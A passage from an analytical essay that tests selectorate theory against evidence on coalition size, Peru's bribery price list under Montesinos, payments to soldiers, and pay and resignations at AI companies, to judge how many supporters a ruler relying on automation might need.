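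The book had treated income in the same way. Clarke and Stone reran 70 of its results with ordinary controls. For a change from the smallest to the largest coalition, the estimates included these:

| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 13.5 years longer | 2.7 years longer |
| Illiteracy | 36 percentage points lower | 13 points lower |
| Political rights, on a seven-point scale | 5.9 points better | 1.2 points better |
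| Government spending, as a share of GDP | 2.3 points higher | 4.5 points lower |
| Yearly growth in income per person | 2.9 percent faster | No clear effect |
| Freedom from corruption | 4.9 points better | No clear effect |

In 33 of the 70 cases, the result either lost statistical significance, meaning that chance could easily explain it, or became significant in the wrong direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 cases.

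Several of the theory's predictions held up in Clarke and Stone's longer 2006 version. Coalition size still had a significant effect on seven of ten health measures and three of four education measures, though most of the effects were much smaller. The estimated effects on black markets and construction, which the book used as signs of private rewards, shrank by about a quarter or less but became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so these tests are inconclusive. The estimated effect on corruption fell by 86 percent.

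Some of the lower estimates may be too low. If a large coalition makes a country richer and wealth makes people live longer, holding income constant hides part of the coalition's effect. But if rich countries are more likely to become democracies, an estimate that doesn't hold income constant wrongly includes effects of wealth. Both may happen, so the true effect on life expectancy could be more than 2.7 years. However, the coalition's effect through income seems small, since its effect on growth disappeared too.

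Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their control variables but not the conclusion that coalition size had little effect. Their new tests controlled for the elements of democracy not already included in W, the measure of coalition size. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

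The two sides reached such different results largely because they control for different things. Three of the four components of W come from Polity, a widely used set of democracy ratings. Clarke and Stone control for the whole Polity score, so they test whether W matters among countries with the same score. This is a harsh test because the score already contains most of W. Morrow and colleagues control only for the part of the score that W does not account for, so any benefit of competitive elections counts in favour of coalition size, even if elections help for some other reason, such as removing incompetent leaders. No choice of control variable can settle whether the benefit comes from holding elections or from needing many supporters, because W barely distinguishes between the two.

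Clarke and Stone also tried a measure that does count people, the share of the electorate whose parties ended up in government. Of 32 results, two supported the theory, ten contradicted it, 17 showed no clear effect and three had too few data. The results suggest that broader governments don't provide more public goods than narrower ones within democracies, but they can't show what happens when a democracy becomes a dictatorship, because the measure covers only 20 democracies.

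Kennedy (2009), in *Survival and Accountability*, criticized the indicators more generally. The new index measures institutions more finely, which addresses part of that criticism, but it still depends on the kinds of institutions that distinguish democracies from other regimes.

### Changes within countries and over a ruler's years in office

Automation would shrink the coalition of an existing state, so the most useful comparison here is of the same country at different times. Melnick and colleagues used the new index to make such comparisons for 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, income, population, growth and natural resources.

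They estimated the effects of two changes. One was a rise in the coalition index from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile of their data. The other was the passage from a leader's first year in office to the tenth. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much the observations typically differ from the average:

| Outcome | Larger coalition | Ten years in office |
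|---|---|---|
| All benefits combined | Up 1 | Down 0.13 |
| Equal access to public services | Up 0.4 | Down 0.1 |
| Private goods as a share of benefits | Down 0.25 | Up 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | Up 1.2 | Down 0.2 |

Their estimates imply that press freedom, which Freedom House rates on a 100-point scale, improves by about 17 points with the larger coalition and declines by about 2 points over the ten years.

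The largest effect in the table, on freedom of assembly, is also the least surprising. The coalition index includes the independence of opposition parties, and a government that represses parties is likely to ban their rallies too, so this result may partly compare two measures of the same repression. The result for public services is more informative because the index doesn't include equal access to services such as clinics. But this outcome only measures whether people get services regardless of their politics, so a country could score well even if the services it gave everyone were few or poor.

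The decline over a leader's years in office fits the prediction that long-serving supporters cost less to keep, but the evidence for it is weaker. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with their own earlier years, the effects on freedom of assembly and torture remained significant, but the others did not. This is a demanding test because the average leader stays only about four years. World Bank figures for spending on health, education and defence also moved in the predicted direction, but the changes were not statistically significant.

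Wong (2017) compared Hong Kong before and after the political change of 1997 with Singapore over the same period. Provision of public goods rose with coalition size, while provision of private goods changed only if supporters' loyalty also changed. In selectorate theory, loyalty depends on the size of the winning coalition relative to the selectorate (W/S), so the study is a rare attempt to separate the effect of coalition size from that of selectorate size. It supports the view that both matter, but two cities are too few to establish how much.

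### Maize vouchers and electricity in Tanzania

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith came much closer to counting a coalition in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, using results from the 2005 presidential election in 119 districts. The ruling party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi (CCM), came first in every one. It needed one vote more than the runner-up to win a district, so the two researchers took the runner-up's total as the size of the coalition that CCM needed there. This was less than 10 percent of the selectorate in about half of the districts.

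The government gave some districts vouchers for subsidised maize seed, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith counted as a private reward. They estimated that doubling the required coalition roughly halved a district's odds of receiving vouchers. Doubling it was also associated with a 57 percent rise in the share of homes with electricity and with seven or eight fewer infant deaths per thousand. A coalition 10 percent larger was associated with 2 percent more health facilities per person. They found no relationship between education spending and coalition size.

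The size of the required coalition had the predicted effect in 88 percent of the tests, while CCM's total vote had a significant effect in only 38 percent. This supports the theory's distinction between the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power and any additional supporters.

The main problem is that the measure of coalition size also measures opposition strength. Opposition parties may do well in places that already have electricity and clinics, perhaps because people there are better connected or less dependent on the government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith controlled for poverty, farm output and population, but they only had data from after one election, so they couldn't account for what each district had before. They also counted road building as a private reward because construction contracts offer opportunities for corruption. Districts with small coalitions got more road building,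 which would count against the theory if we treated roads as a public good.

Their account of Tanzania's parliament shows how a ruler can need fewer supporters without removing anyone. The president needed 162 of 323 seats for a majority. A party received about one indirectly elected member for every three ordinary seats it won, and the president could also rely on 16 appointed or otherwise loyal members, so winning 111 ordinary seats was enough. When the party won about 207, it also gained more loyal indirectly elected members. The president then needed the votes of only 79 or 80 of the directly elected members, and could more easily do without any one of them.

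### Expert estimates and the survival of regimes

In their review *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson (2015) questioned whether selectorates and winning coalitions in autocracies follow from institutional rules. If they don't, an index built from those rules may be measuring something else.

In *Behind the Throne* (2025), Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues took a more direct approach and had about 1,000 experts estimate the share of the population that kept each regime in power. The estimates cover about 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. A group counted as supporters only if it favoured the regime and could endanger it by withdrawing support. The experts chose from five categories, ranging from about 1 percent of the population or less to more than 30 percent, and a statistical model combined their answers into a continuous score.

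The average score was 1.4 for democracies, 0.9 for autocracies with a dominant party and –0.2 for other autocracies, so institutions give a rough idea of coalition size. But more than a tenth of the observations for military regimes scored higher than the median dominant-party regime. Egypt's military regime under Nasser scored about 1.3, while Bolivia's in the 1820s and 1830s scored well below –2. Knutsen and colleagues therefore warn against using an autocracy's type as a substitute for its coalition size.

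Popularity isn't a good substitute either. In another dataset, an estimated 62 percent of Rwanda's population supported its leader in 1980, but the regime's score for effective support was 0.40, below the world median of 0.77. The experts named party elites and military officers among its support groups.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) use these data in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* and report that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions last longer, even among autocracies alone. With coalition size held constant, an otherwise average regime supported by one social group had about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the next year, compared with less than 4 percent for one supported by ten or more groups. If these risks stayed constant, half of the single-group regimes would fall within about seven years, while it would take at least 17 years for half of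 the regimes with ten or more groups to fall.

This is consistent with the finding that autocrats stay in office longer than democratic leaders. A democratic regime survives when voters replace a president, whereas the fall of a dictator may end the whole regime. Long careers for individual autocrats are therefore poor evidence that a small coalition makes the regime safe.

The advantage of a larger coalition also depends on the type of threat. Kiflemariam and Knutsen estimate that a larger coalition reduced the risk that a popular uprising would bring down the regime, but not the risk of a military coup or of a leader overturning the regime's own rules. If automated forces could suppress any uprising, a ruler would therefore lose one of the main benefits of having many supporters.

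### Oil revenue and welfare

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments whose revenue requires little work from most citizens. If rulers provide public services mainly because they need productive taxpayers, oil states should provide fewer public services than other states.

Regressions by Melnick and colleagues show a modest effect of this kind. Their estimates imply that if a country went from having no natural-resource income to having resource income worth half its GDP, equal access to public services would fall by about half as much as it would if the coalition index dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. The share of benefits going to private goods would rise by about as much as it would after that drop in the index. They found no significant effect on freedom of assembly, although the study of revolt discussed earlier linked oil to later losses of freedom where the coalition was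 small.

Oil states differ widely around these averages. Some, including monarchies with small coalitions, provide generous welfare, while others leave most people poor. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argued that the difference depends on whether rulers have faced a movement that wanted to seize the central government. Such a movement can appeal to the whole population, so the ruler has a reason to win people over first, using oil money.

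Eibl and Hertog developed this argument from the case of Oman. Sultan Said bin Taimur spent little on public services, even after oil exports began in 1967. By then a rebellion had broken out in the southern region of Dhofar, and its leaders soon aimed to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. In 1970 the sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed him with British help. Qaboos fought the rebels and used oil revenue to rapidly expand schools, health care and other services.

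To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that had faced subversive movements with similar countries that had not. One method combined several unaffected countries into an artificial comparison country that had followed the same path as the affected one before the threat appeared. Threats to the central government were followed by better long-term welfare outcomes in oil-rich countries, but not in oil-poor ones. Other kinds of subversion had no such effect, even in oil-rich countries. A separatist movement, for example, may threaten only one region, so the ruler has less reason to pay for welfare everywhere.

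Rulers whose revenue doesn't depend on citizens therefore don't necessarily neglect them, but in this account they are generous out of fear. They can also combine generosity with repression, since a hospital doesn't help people organise a revolt as a free press does.

Oil states still depend on many soldiers, police and officials, and a revolution can succeed when those people refuse to fight. These states therefore show what may happen when a ruler no longer needs taxpayers, but not what happens when machines have also removed the ruler's fear of revolution.

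### From 1 percent of the population to a few thousand people

In a country of 80 million people, the lowest category in the survey by Knutsen and colleagues includes every coalition of up to about 800,000. An expert would have to give the same answer for a coalition of 4,000 as for one 200 times larger. The new index of W adds detail about parties, elections and succession, but neither it nor the original index distinguishes thousands of supporters from hundreds of thousands.

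We also can't simply extend the trend. Melnick and colleagues' estimates imply that lowering the coalition index from 0.4 to 0 would reduce equal access to public services by another 0.4 standard deviations. But a score of 0 only means that a country has the most closed institutions in the data, not that its ruler depends on nobody or on any particular number of people. Many countries' institutions also changed only modestly during the period, so there is little evidence about what a sudden collapse of the coalition would do.

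This matters less for public goods than it might seem, because in the single-round model most of the loss happens as a democracy becomes an ordinary autocracy, a change the country data cover. In the running example, a further fall from 800,000 supporters to 4,000 would threaten only public goods that cost between $40 million and $8 billion.

The gap is much more serious for the price of loyalty. In the repeated-play model, the same fall leaves the ruler's total bill almost unchanged but raises the payment to each supporter about 200-fold. Country statistics can't test this, because a rating of public-sector corruption doesn't show whether a minister received $250,000 or $50 million.

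## Bribery records: what Peru's secret-police chief paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's national intelligence service for Alberto Fujimori, who was president from 1990 to 2000. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, made many of those he bribed sign receipts or contracts, and had the meetings videotaped. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid judges, politicians and media owners between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure a third term for Fujimori.

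During those years Peru had elections, opposition parties, courts and private television, so Montesinos had to pay people who could check the government as well as people in it.

### The price list

McMillan and Zoido worked from receipts that a journalist gave them, transcripts of tapes from 66 meetings, congressional reports, interviews, and testimony from subordinates who had received shorter sentences for talking. The record is incomplete because Peru's Congress had released only a fraction of the more than 1,600 tapes it held. Many Peruvians also believe that Fujimori took several hundred more when he fled.

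The main prices were as follows:

| Recipients | Usual monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is the least certain. The receipts add up to about $100,000, if each one records a monthly payment. The rest of the total is an estimate for 26 other judges who reportedly took bribes of unknown size.

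It is also unclear how much Channel 5 got. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month, and Channel 2 got $500,000. McMillan and Zoido say Channel 5 got about the same as Channel 2, but they also list a $9 million contract with Channel 5. If that contract ran for six months, like the other two, Channel 5 got $1.5 million a month, which fits the total better.

They conclude that a television owner typically cost about a hundred times as much as a politician. If a typical politician's price was $15,000, that ratio is right for Channel 4, but Channel 2 cost only about 33 times as much.

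People received favors as well as cash. A judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son, and an American education for his daughter. One congressman apparently changed parties in return for help in court, without receiving any money. The government also became the country's biggest advertiser, which let it send more money to friendly newspapers and channels.

Montesinos also paid Fujimori's own side. The listed payments to six members of the president's party and three ministers come to $148,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori needed these payments because he had entered politics without a party and had to build one.

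Montesinos could afford all of this. The bribes to the three groups in the table came to roughly $3.5 million a month, while his bookkeeper estimated that the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000.

### Why politicians were cheap and television was expensive

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. Because he was bribing only 17 of the 69 opposition members, he could pass over anyone who asked for too much. The models of vote buying would lead us to expect him to buy more defectors than the ten he needed.

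Even so, some of these replaceable people bargained for more. One congressman turned down $5,000 a month, saying he would spend it in a week, and got $20,000. Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar held out for about three weeks and got $50,000, perhaps partly because her husband was a mayor whose support came with hers. Montesinos could probably have forced prices lower, but McMillan and Zoido think he may have left people some profit so that they would want to keep dealing with him.

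Judges were also replaceable, because by 1997 the government could dismiss the 73 percent who held provisional posts. Montesinos had some power to steer sensitive lower-court cases to friendly judges, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five votes.

Montesinos needed to buy every popular television channel, because any one he missed could still broadcast a scandal to millions of people. He could do without any one politician or judge. Under Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining model, which McMillan and Zoido apply, politicians and judges should therefore get little more than it takes to overcome their scruples, while each channel should get a sizeable share of what control of the country is worth.

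The prices fit this explanation only roughly. If Channels 2 and 4 could each have brought down the government, they would have been paid the same under the simplest version of the model. Channel 4 got three times as much as Channel 2, so audience size seems to have mattered as well.

### Rich owners and large audiences

A simpler explanation for the television owners' higher bribes is that they were rich. An extra $10,000 a month was two or three times a senior judge's salary, but it might not have interested the owner of a television channel. However, the channels were heavily in debt. Two owed about $13 million to a single bank, which Montesinos persuaded to refinance the loans. The debts reportedly made the owners more willing to take bribes, so they might have charged even more if their businesses had been healthy.

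McMillan and Zoido put more weight on television's ability to inform everyone at once. A citizen who learns of a government crime may be unwilling to protest alone, but may protest if everyone else has seen the same broadcast and knows that others have seen it. In Lima, 95 percent of households had a television. The serious newspaper *El Comercio* had a print run of 80,000, and Montesinos said on tape that he didn't care what it published. But he paid the tabloids, which poorer Peruvians read. One received about $60,000 a month, at $3,000 to $4,000 per front-page headline.

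Audience size and hold-up power partly overlap as explanations, because hold-up power is worth little to someone who can't do much damage. Montesinos couldn't stop *El Comercio* from publishing what it liked, but he didn't expect it to do much harm. We can't tell from the prices how much of Channel 4's $1.5 million was due to audience size and how much to hold-up power, because the popular channels had both.

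### An owner who refused

The price list covers only people who accepted bribes. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had refused $19 million to give the government a veto over the channel's news. In 1997 the channel reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. The government then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders.

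Replacing Ivcher was politically damaging. It led to demonstrations in Lima and a resolution in the US House of Representatives, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court heard the case. The new owners also wanted money, and whoever controlled Channel 2 could still do the government the same harm. Their contract of November 1999 gave them $500,000 a month, so Ivcher's reported offer would have covered just over three years of payments to them.

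No court would have enforced that contract, so Montesinos had to give both sides a reason to keep it. He paid the channel in monthly instalments, and in return he reviewed each day's news before it aired. The channel gave him a letter of credit for the amount he paid, and he was to destroy the letter once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, rising to 5 percent after a week. Either side could also ruin the other by revealing the deal.

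### The channel he left out

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He may have thought it was harmless. It also belonged to *El Comercio*, whose owners were financially secure and may have valued their reputation too highly to sell.

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape that showed him paying the congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. Two opposition congressmen obtained it, and one of them played it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. The other, Luis Iberico, was a former journalist whom Channel 9 had dismissed in return for $50,000 from Montesinos. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, although Montesinos had warned their owners that if he fell, they would fall with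 him. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

We don't know whether those channels were still receiving money. The contracts with Channels 2 and 4 ran only until April 2000, around the time of the election, though McMillan and Zoido say payments may have continued. Even owners who were still being paid had less reason to stay loyal once they thought the government might fall.

Exposure doesn't always bring down a government. In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes, but Kuchma survived the protests that followed. Peru's government was already weak. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 percent a year since 1998, and a blatantly rigged election had brought people onto the streets a few months earlier. Montesinos's bribes, which left out Channel N, therefore show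 how dangerous he thought each channel was, not necessarily how dangerous it really was.

### Channel owners and engineers

The Peruvian prices support the prediction that people with hold-up power cost far more than those who can be outvoted or passed over.

But a channel owner's power depended on the public. Broadcasting a scandal was dangerous to the government because Peruvians could still force it out. If automated forces made revolt hopeless, a ruler might not need to pay television owners. An engineer who could shut down the power supply would still have leverage, because the shutdown would do damage whether or not the public heard about it.

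Montesinos used threats as well as money. He ran death squads and reportedly blackmailed army officers with films from a brothel where he had hidden cameras. He said he avoided violence against prominent people because the consequences would be too serious, and McMillan and Zoido suggest that it could have made others reluctant to deal with him. Still, everyone he paid knew what had happened to Ivcher. They might have asked for more if they had felt safe, so an engineer whom a ruler can't risk harming could be more expensive than we would expect from these prices.

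Secrecy could have raised or lowered the price of a bribe. Recipients risked disgrace and prison, for which they would want compensation, but once they had taken the money, Montesinos could threaten them with the evidence. A ruler who pays engineers openly doesn't have to compensate them for that risk, but can't threaten to expose the payments.

Montesinos may be the closest Peruvian parallel to an irreplaceable engineer. His tapes could destroy the president, so Fujimori couldn't safely dismiss him. Investigators later traced more than $200 million to his foreign bank accounts, nearly five years' worth of the bribes in the table. Fujimori hadn't agreed to pay him that much, since Montesinos also took money from arms deals and other illegal business, but the total suggests how much someone in that position can take.

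### Payments to soldiers

The Peruvian price list leaves out the army, which Montesinos controlled mainly through promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. Evidence of what soldiers have received in cash has to come from elsewhere.

*Black Marks* (Goda, 2000) examines the large secret payments Hitler made to his senior officers during the Second World War. A field marshal received 4,000 Reichsmarks a month tax-free, or 48,000 a year, on top of a salary of 26,000. Officers who had criticised Hitler's military leadership tended to receive more than convinced Nazis, as selectorate theory predicts for people with less affinity for a ruler. The payments didn't always secure loyalty. Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben was a recipient but still joined the July 1944 plot against Hitler.

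A more recent case involves a group about as large as the coalitions in the running example. In January 2017, soldiers in Ivory Coast mutinied in as many as nine cities. Most were former rebels who had helped President Alassane Ouattara take power and thought he owed them for it. According to *Mutiny in Côte d'Ivoire* (Schiel, Faulkner and Powell 2017), the government promised about 8,500 of them 12 million CFA francs each (roughly $19,000). It paid 5 million and then tried to avoid paying the rest. In May a spokesman for the soldiers gave up their claim on national television, but the others revolted the next day, and the government agreed to pay in full.

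Naharnet's *Ivory Coast Economic 'Miracle' Risks Morphing into Mirage* gives the annual state budget as 6,500 billion francs, so the deal cost about 1.6 percent of it. In the repeated-play model, with the patience we assumed, loyalty never costs less than a tenth of revenue. The comparison is loose, because the soldiers also drew salaries, the deal left out most of the army, and no challenger was offering them the whole budget. But it suggests that a ruler may be able to satisfy several thousand armed men for much less than the model's minimum when no rival is bidding for them.

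These men had leverage only because they refused together. In February, a smaller group of special forces soldiers in the town of Adiaké revolted to get a similar deal. The government turned them down, and within a week the army's chief of staff announced that they had apologised.

By the end of the year, the government wanted fewer soldiers and planned to pay thousands of them 15 million francs each to leave, 3 million more than the mutineers had won by rebelling, according to Reuters' *Ivory Coast offering $26,000 buyouts to reduce army size* (2017). A ruler who wants to replace an army with machines might have to make a similar offer, because soldiers who expect to lose their jobs can still mutiny until the machines are ready.

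## Pay and resignations at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, each employ several thousand people, about as many as the coalition in the running example. Other technology firms compete hard to hire these employees, and figures for what it costs to keep them have become public. Those figures are the best current evidence of what a few thousand scarce specialists cost.

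### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

Fore (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's 2025 stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees. The total is about $6 billion, or 46.2 percent of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* notes that this percentage is based on projections for the year. In the year before going public, 18 other technology companies spent an average of about 6 percent of revenue on stock awards, and Google spent 14.6 percent.

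Anthropic published its figures on 2 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share listing. Staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), or about $107,000 per employee a month. Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of this (IT之家, 2026, *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光*). The other $600 million, or about $38,000 per employee a month, went on salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

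| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 4,000 | About 5,300 |
| What the cost includes | Stock awards only | All pay, benefits and payroll taxes |
| Total | $6 billion in the year | $1.7 billion in the quarter |
| Cost per employee at a yearly rate | $1.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Share of revenue | 46% | 10% |

The cost per person is similar, but the shares of revenue differ widely, mainly because Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly. In 2023 its staff cost more than twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026 they cost $3.2 billion, or 19 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). By the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion, the share had fallen to 10 percent.

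In Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining model, workers' pay rises in proportion to what they produce. At Anthropic, pay per worker fell far behind revenue per worker within a year. This is probably because the company has to match what OpenAI, Google or Meta would offer the same person, and those offers don't automatically rise with Anthropic's revenue. If a ruler could also hire at the market rate, 4,000 specialists at $1.5 million each would cost $6 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the running example's $2 trillion in revenue. If the specialists could claim 46 percent of revenue, the figure at OpenAI, they would cost $920 billion. OpenAI's percentage was that high because its revenue was only about $13 billion, so $6 billion is the better guide as long as the specialists can't stop the work.

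As a fraction of revenue, the workers' share looks smaller than it is, because AI companies spend most of their income on computing. Anthropic's third-quarter loss included a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without that charge, and before paying its staff, the company would have had about $3.1 billion left. Its staff received more than half of that. This is close to the even split that bargaining models assume, but the fraction depends heavily on how much the company chooses to spend on computers for future AI models.

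### People and computers

As of 2 November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with some lasting two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, the total comes to $45 billion a year, between six and seven times the annual cost of its staff at the third-quarter rate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his company's commitments were about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, or 29 times OpenAI's stock awards for 2025.

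Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion combined in 2026, according to figures *Fortune* published that October. OpenAI's stock awards and a year of Anthropic's staff costs together come to less than 2 percent of that.

A ruler who can afford the machines can therefore afford the people who run them, even at double or triple their present pay. But expensive machines also make a stoppage more costly. If a walkout idled computers that cost $45 billion a year, it would waste more than $850 million a week, about half of what Anthropic spends on all its staff in a quarter. Workers who could cause such a stoppage could ask for a good part of that sum. Hardly anyone at these companies seems to be in that position today, since a firm that loses one engineer can usually hire another from a competitor.

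### From stock awards to fortunes

The yearly cost of stock awards can differ greatly from what employees end up with. Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each before trading began on 19 November 2026. At that price, the shares tied to employees' options and restricted stock units (promises of shares to people who stay long enough) were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Divided among 5,300 employees, this is $43.9 million each.

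That average probably overstates what current staff hold, since former employees also own some of the awards. Holdings are also uneven. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) includes an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a lower count of at least 400 for the second group.

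Anthropic's employees received an average of $43.9 million once, for several years of work. The ruler in the repeated-play model pays each supporter a similar amount, $50 million, but does so every year to stop them from defecting. Much of the employees' windfall was also luck. Their options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, about one twenty-eighth of the offer price, and nobody had to promise them $44 million to get them to join. The cost the company recorded for its awards is a better measure of what it took to recruit and keep them.

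The windfall could still change what their loyalty costs. People who resign generally keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, so only the unearned shares give them a reason to stay. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Each sale turns part of an employee's stake into money they can keep whatever happens to the company. Rich employees are also harder to tempt. On the square-root assumption used earlier, someone with $44 million needs a payment about ten times as large as someone with $440,000 does to make up for the same objection.

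Some of these people plan to give much of the money away. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations was larger than the quarter's staff bill. A bigger payment could still win over generous people, because it would let them do more for the causes they support. It is less likely to work if the person offering it threatens those causes.

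### What a salary leaves out

These wages are high partly because employers compete for one another's staff. Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. A ruler who controlled every AI company in the country, and could stop specialists from leaving the country, would have no competing offers to match. Most specialists might then earn far less than they do now. The few who were irreplaceable could still demand high pay by threatening to stop work, so today's average wage could be far more than the ruler would have to pay most specialists and far less than the ruler would have to pay those few.

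The average also covers salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. Tim Tully, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told *Fortune* that research scientists at a well-funded start-up can receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. The case suggests that even pay this high doesn't guarantee that someone will stay, though the researcher may simply have had a better offer.

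A larger omission is the extra money people would want for doing something wrong. A salary pays for work that is legal and that most employees regard as useful. Helping someone hold power unlawfully could mean prison if the attempt fails, and guilt even if it succeeds. Suppose each of 4,000 people wanted another $20 million to make up for this, the higher personal cost used earlier for the engineers voting on surveillance. The total would be $80 billion, more than thirteen times their ordinary pay but only 4 percent of the ruler's revenue for one year. A rich state could afford that, but some people might refuse any amount, and we can't work out how many from pay figures.

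Shares complicate this further because they reward staff for the success of one company. If the head of that company were seizing power, employees might expect to become much richer by helping. If an outside ruler were taking over the company, the same shares would give them a reason to resist. Either way, shares are valuable because courts protect their owners, and a ruler above the law could cancel them at any time. Employees would have to trust the ruler not to do so, and Myerson thought autocrats find it hard to make such promises credible.

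### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, not to investors or to employees with shares.

Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The letter said that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs for all of them. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to come back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

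Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned.

The episode is strong evidence that employees can overrule the people with formal authority if they refuse together. Altman formally needed the support of a few directors, but the directors found that they couldn't run the company without its employees. The company could have replaced most of the signatories individually, but not 700 of them in a week.

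The letter is much weaker evidence about whether money outweighs conviction, because either could lead an employee to sign. Many of the staff liked and trusted Altman. The signatories also accused the board of incompetence and of telling managers that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, so they could believe they were defending the mission. A sale that depended on Altman staying away would have tested their motives far better.

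Signing was also unusually safe. Microsoft's offer let employees carry out their threat without losing their careers, and the board couldn't arrest anyone. Engineers who defied a dictator might have nowhere else to go. But once most of an office has signed, the rest may sign mainly to avoid standing out. A ruler could benefit from the same pressure, particularly if the staff all expected to become rich under the current leadership.

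Anthropic's rules also give its staff little formal power over who leads the company. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares for employees that can vote only on limited matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, while an independent trust chooses a majority of the board. In selectorate theory, the trustees are much closer to a winning coalition than the 5,300 employees. OpenAI's directors had even clearer authority in 2023, but a united staff overcame it in less than a week.

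### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

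Both cases count against the idea that high pay can keep everybody. Coxon left about two months before Anthropic's listing, when giving up any unearned shares would have been expensive. Anthropic lists such departures as a business risk in its prospectus, warning that many employees joined because of its safety mission and that some may leave if they think it is failing to live up to its values (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, and this one has about 94 pages of them, so the warning is weak evidence of how many people would leave.

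Two well-known resignations are also a small number for workforces of thousands. Some of the colleagues who stayed probably disagree with Coxon and Robinson about the danger, and others may share their fears but think they can do more good from inside. We therefore can't assume that everyone who stayed set aside their conscience for the pay.

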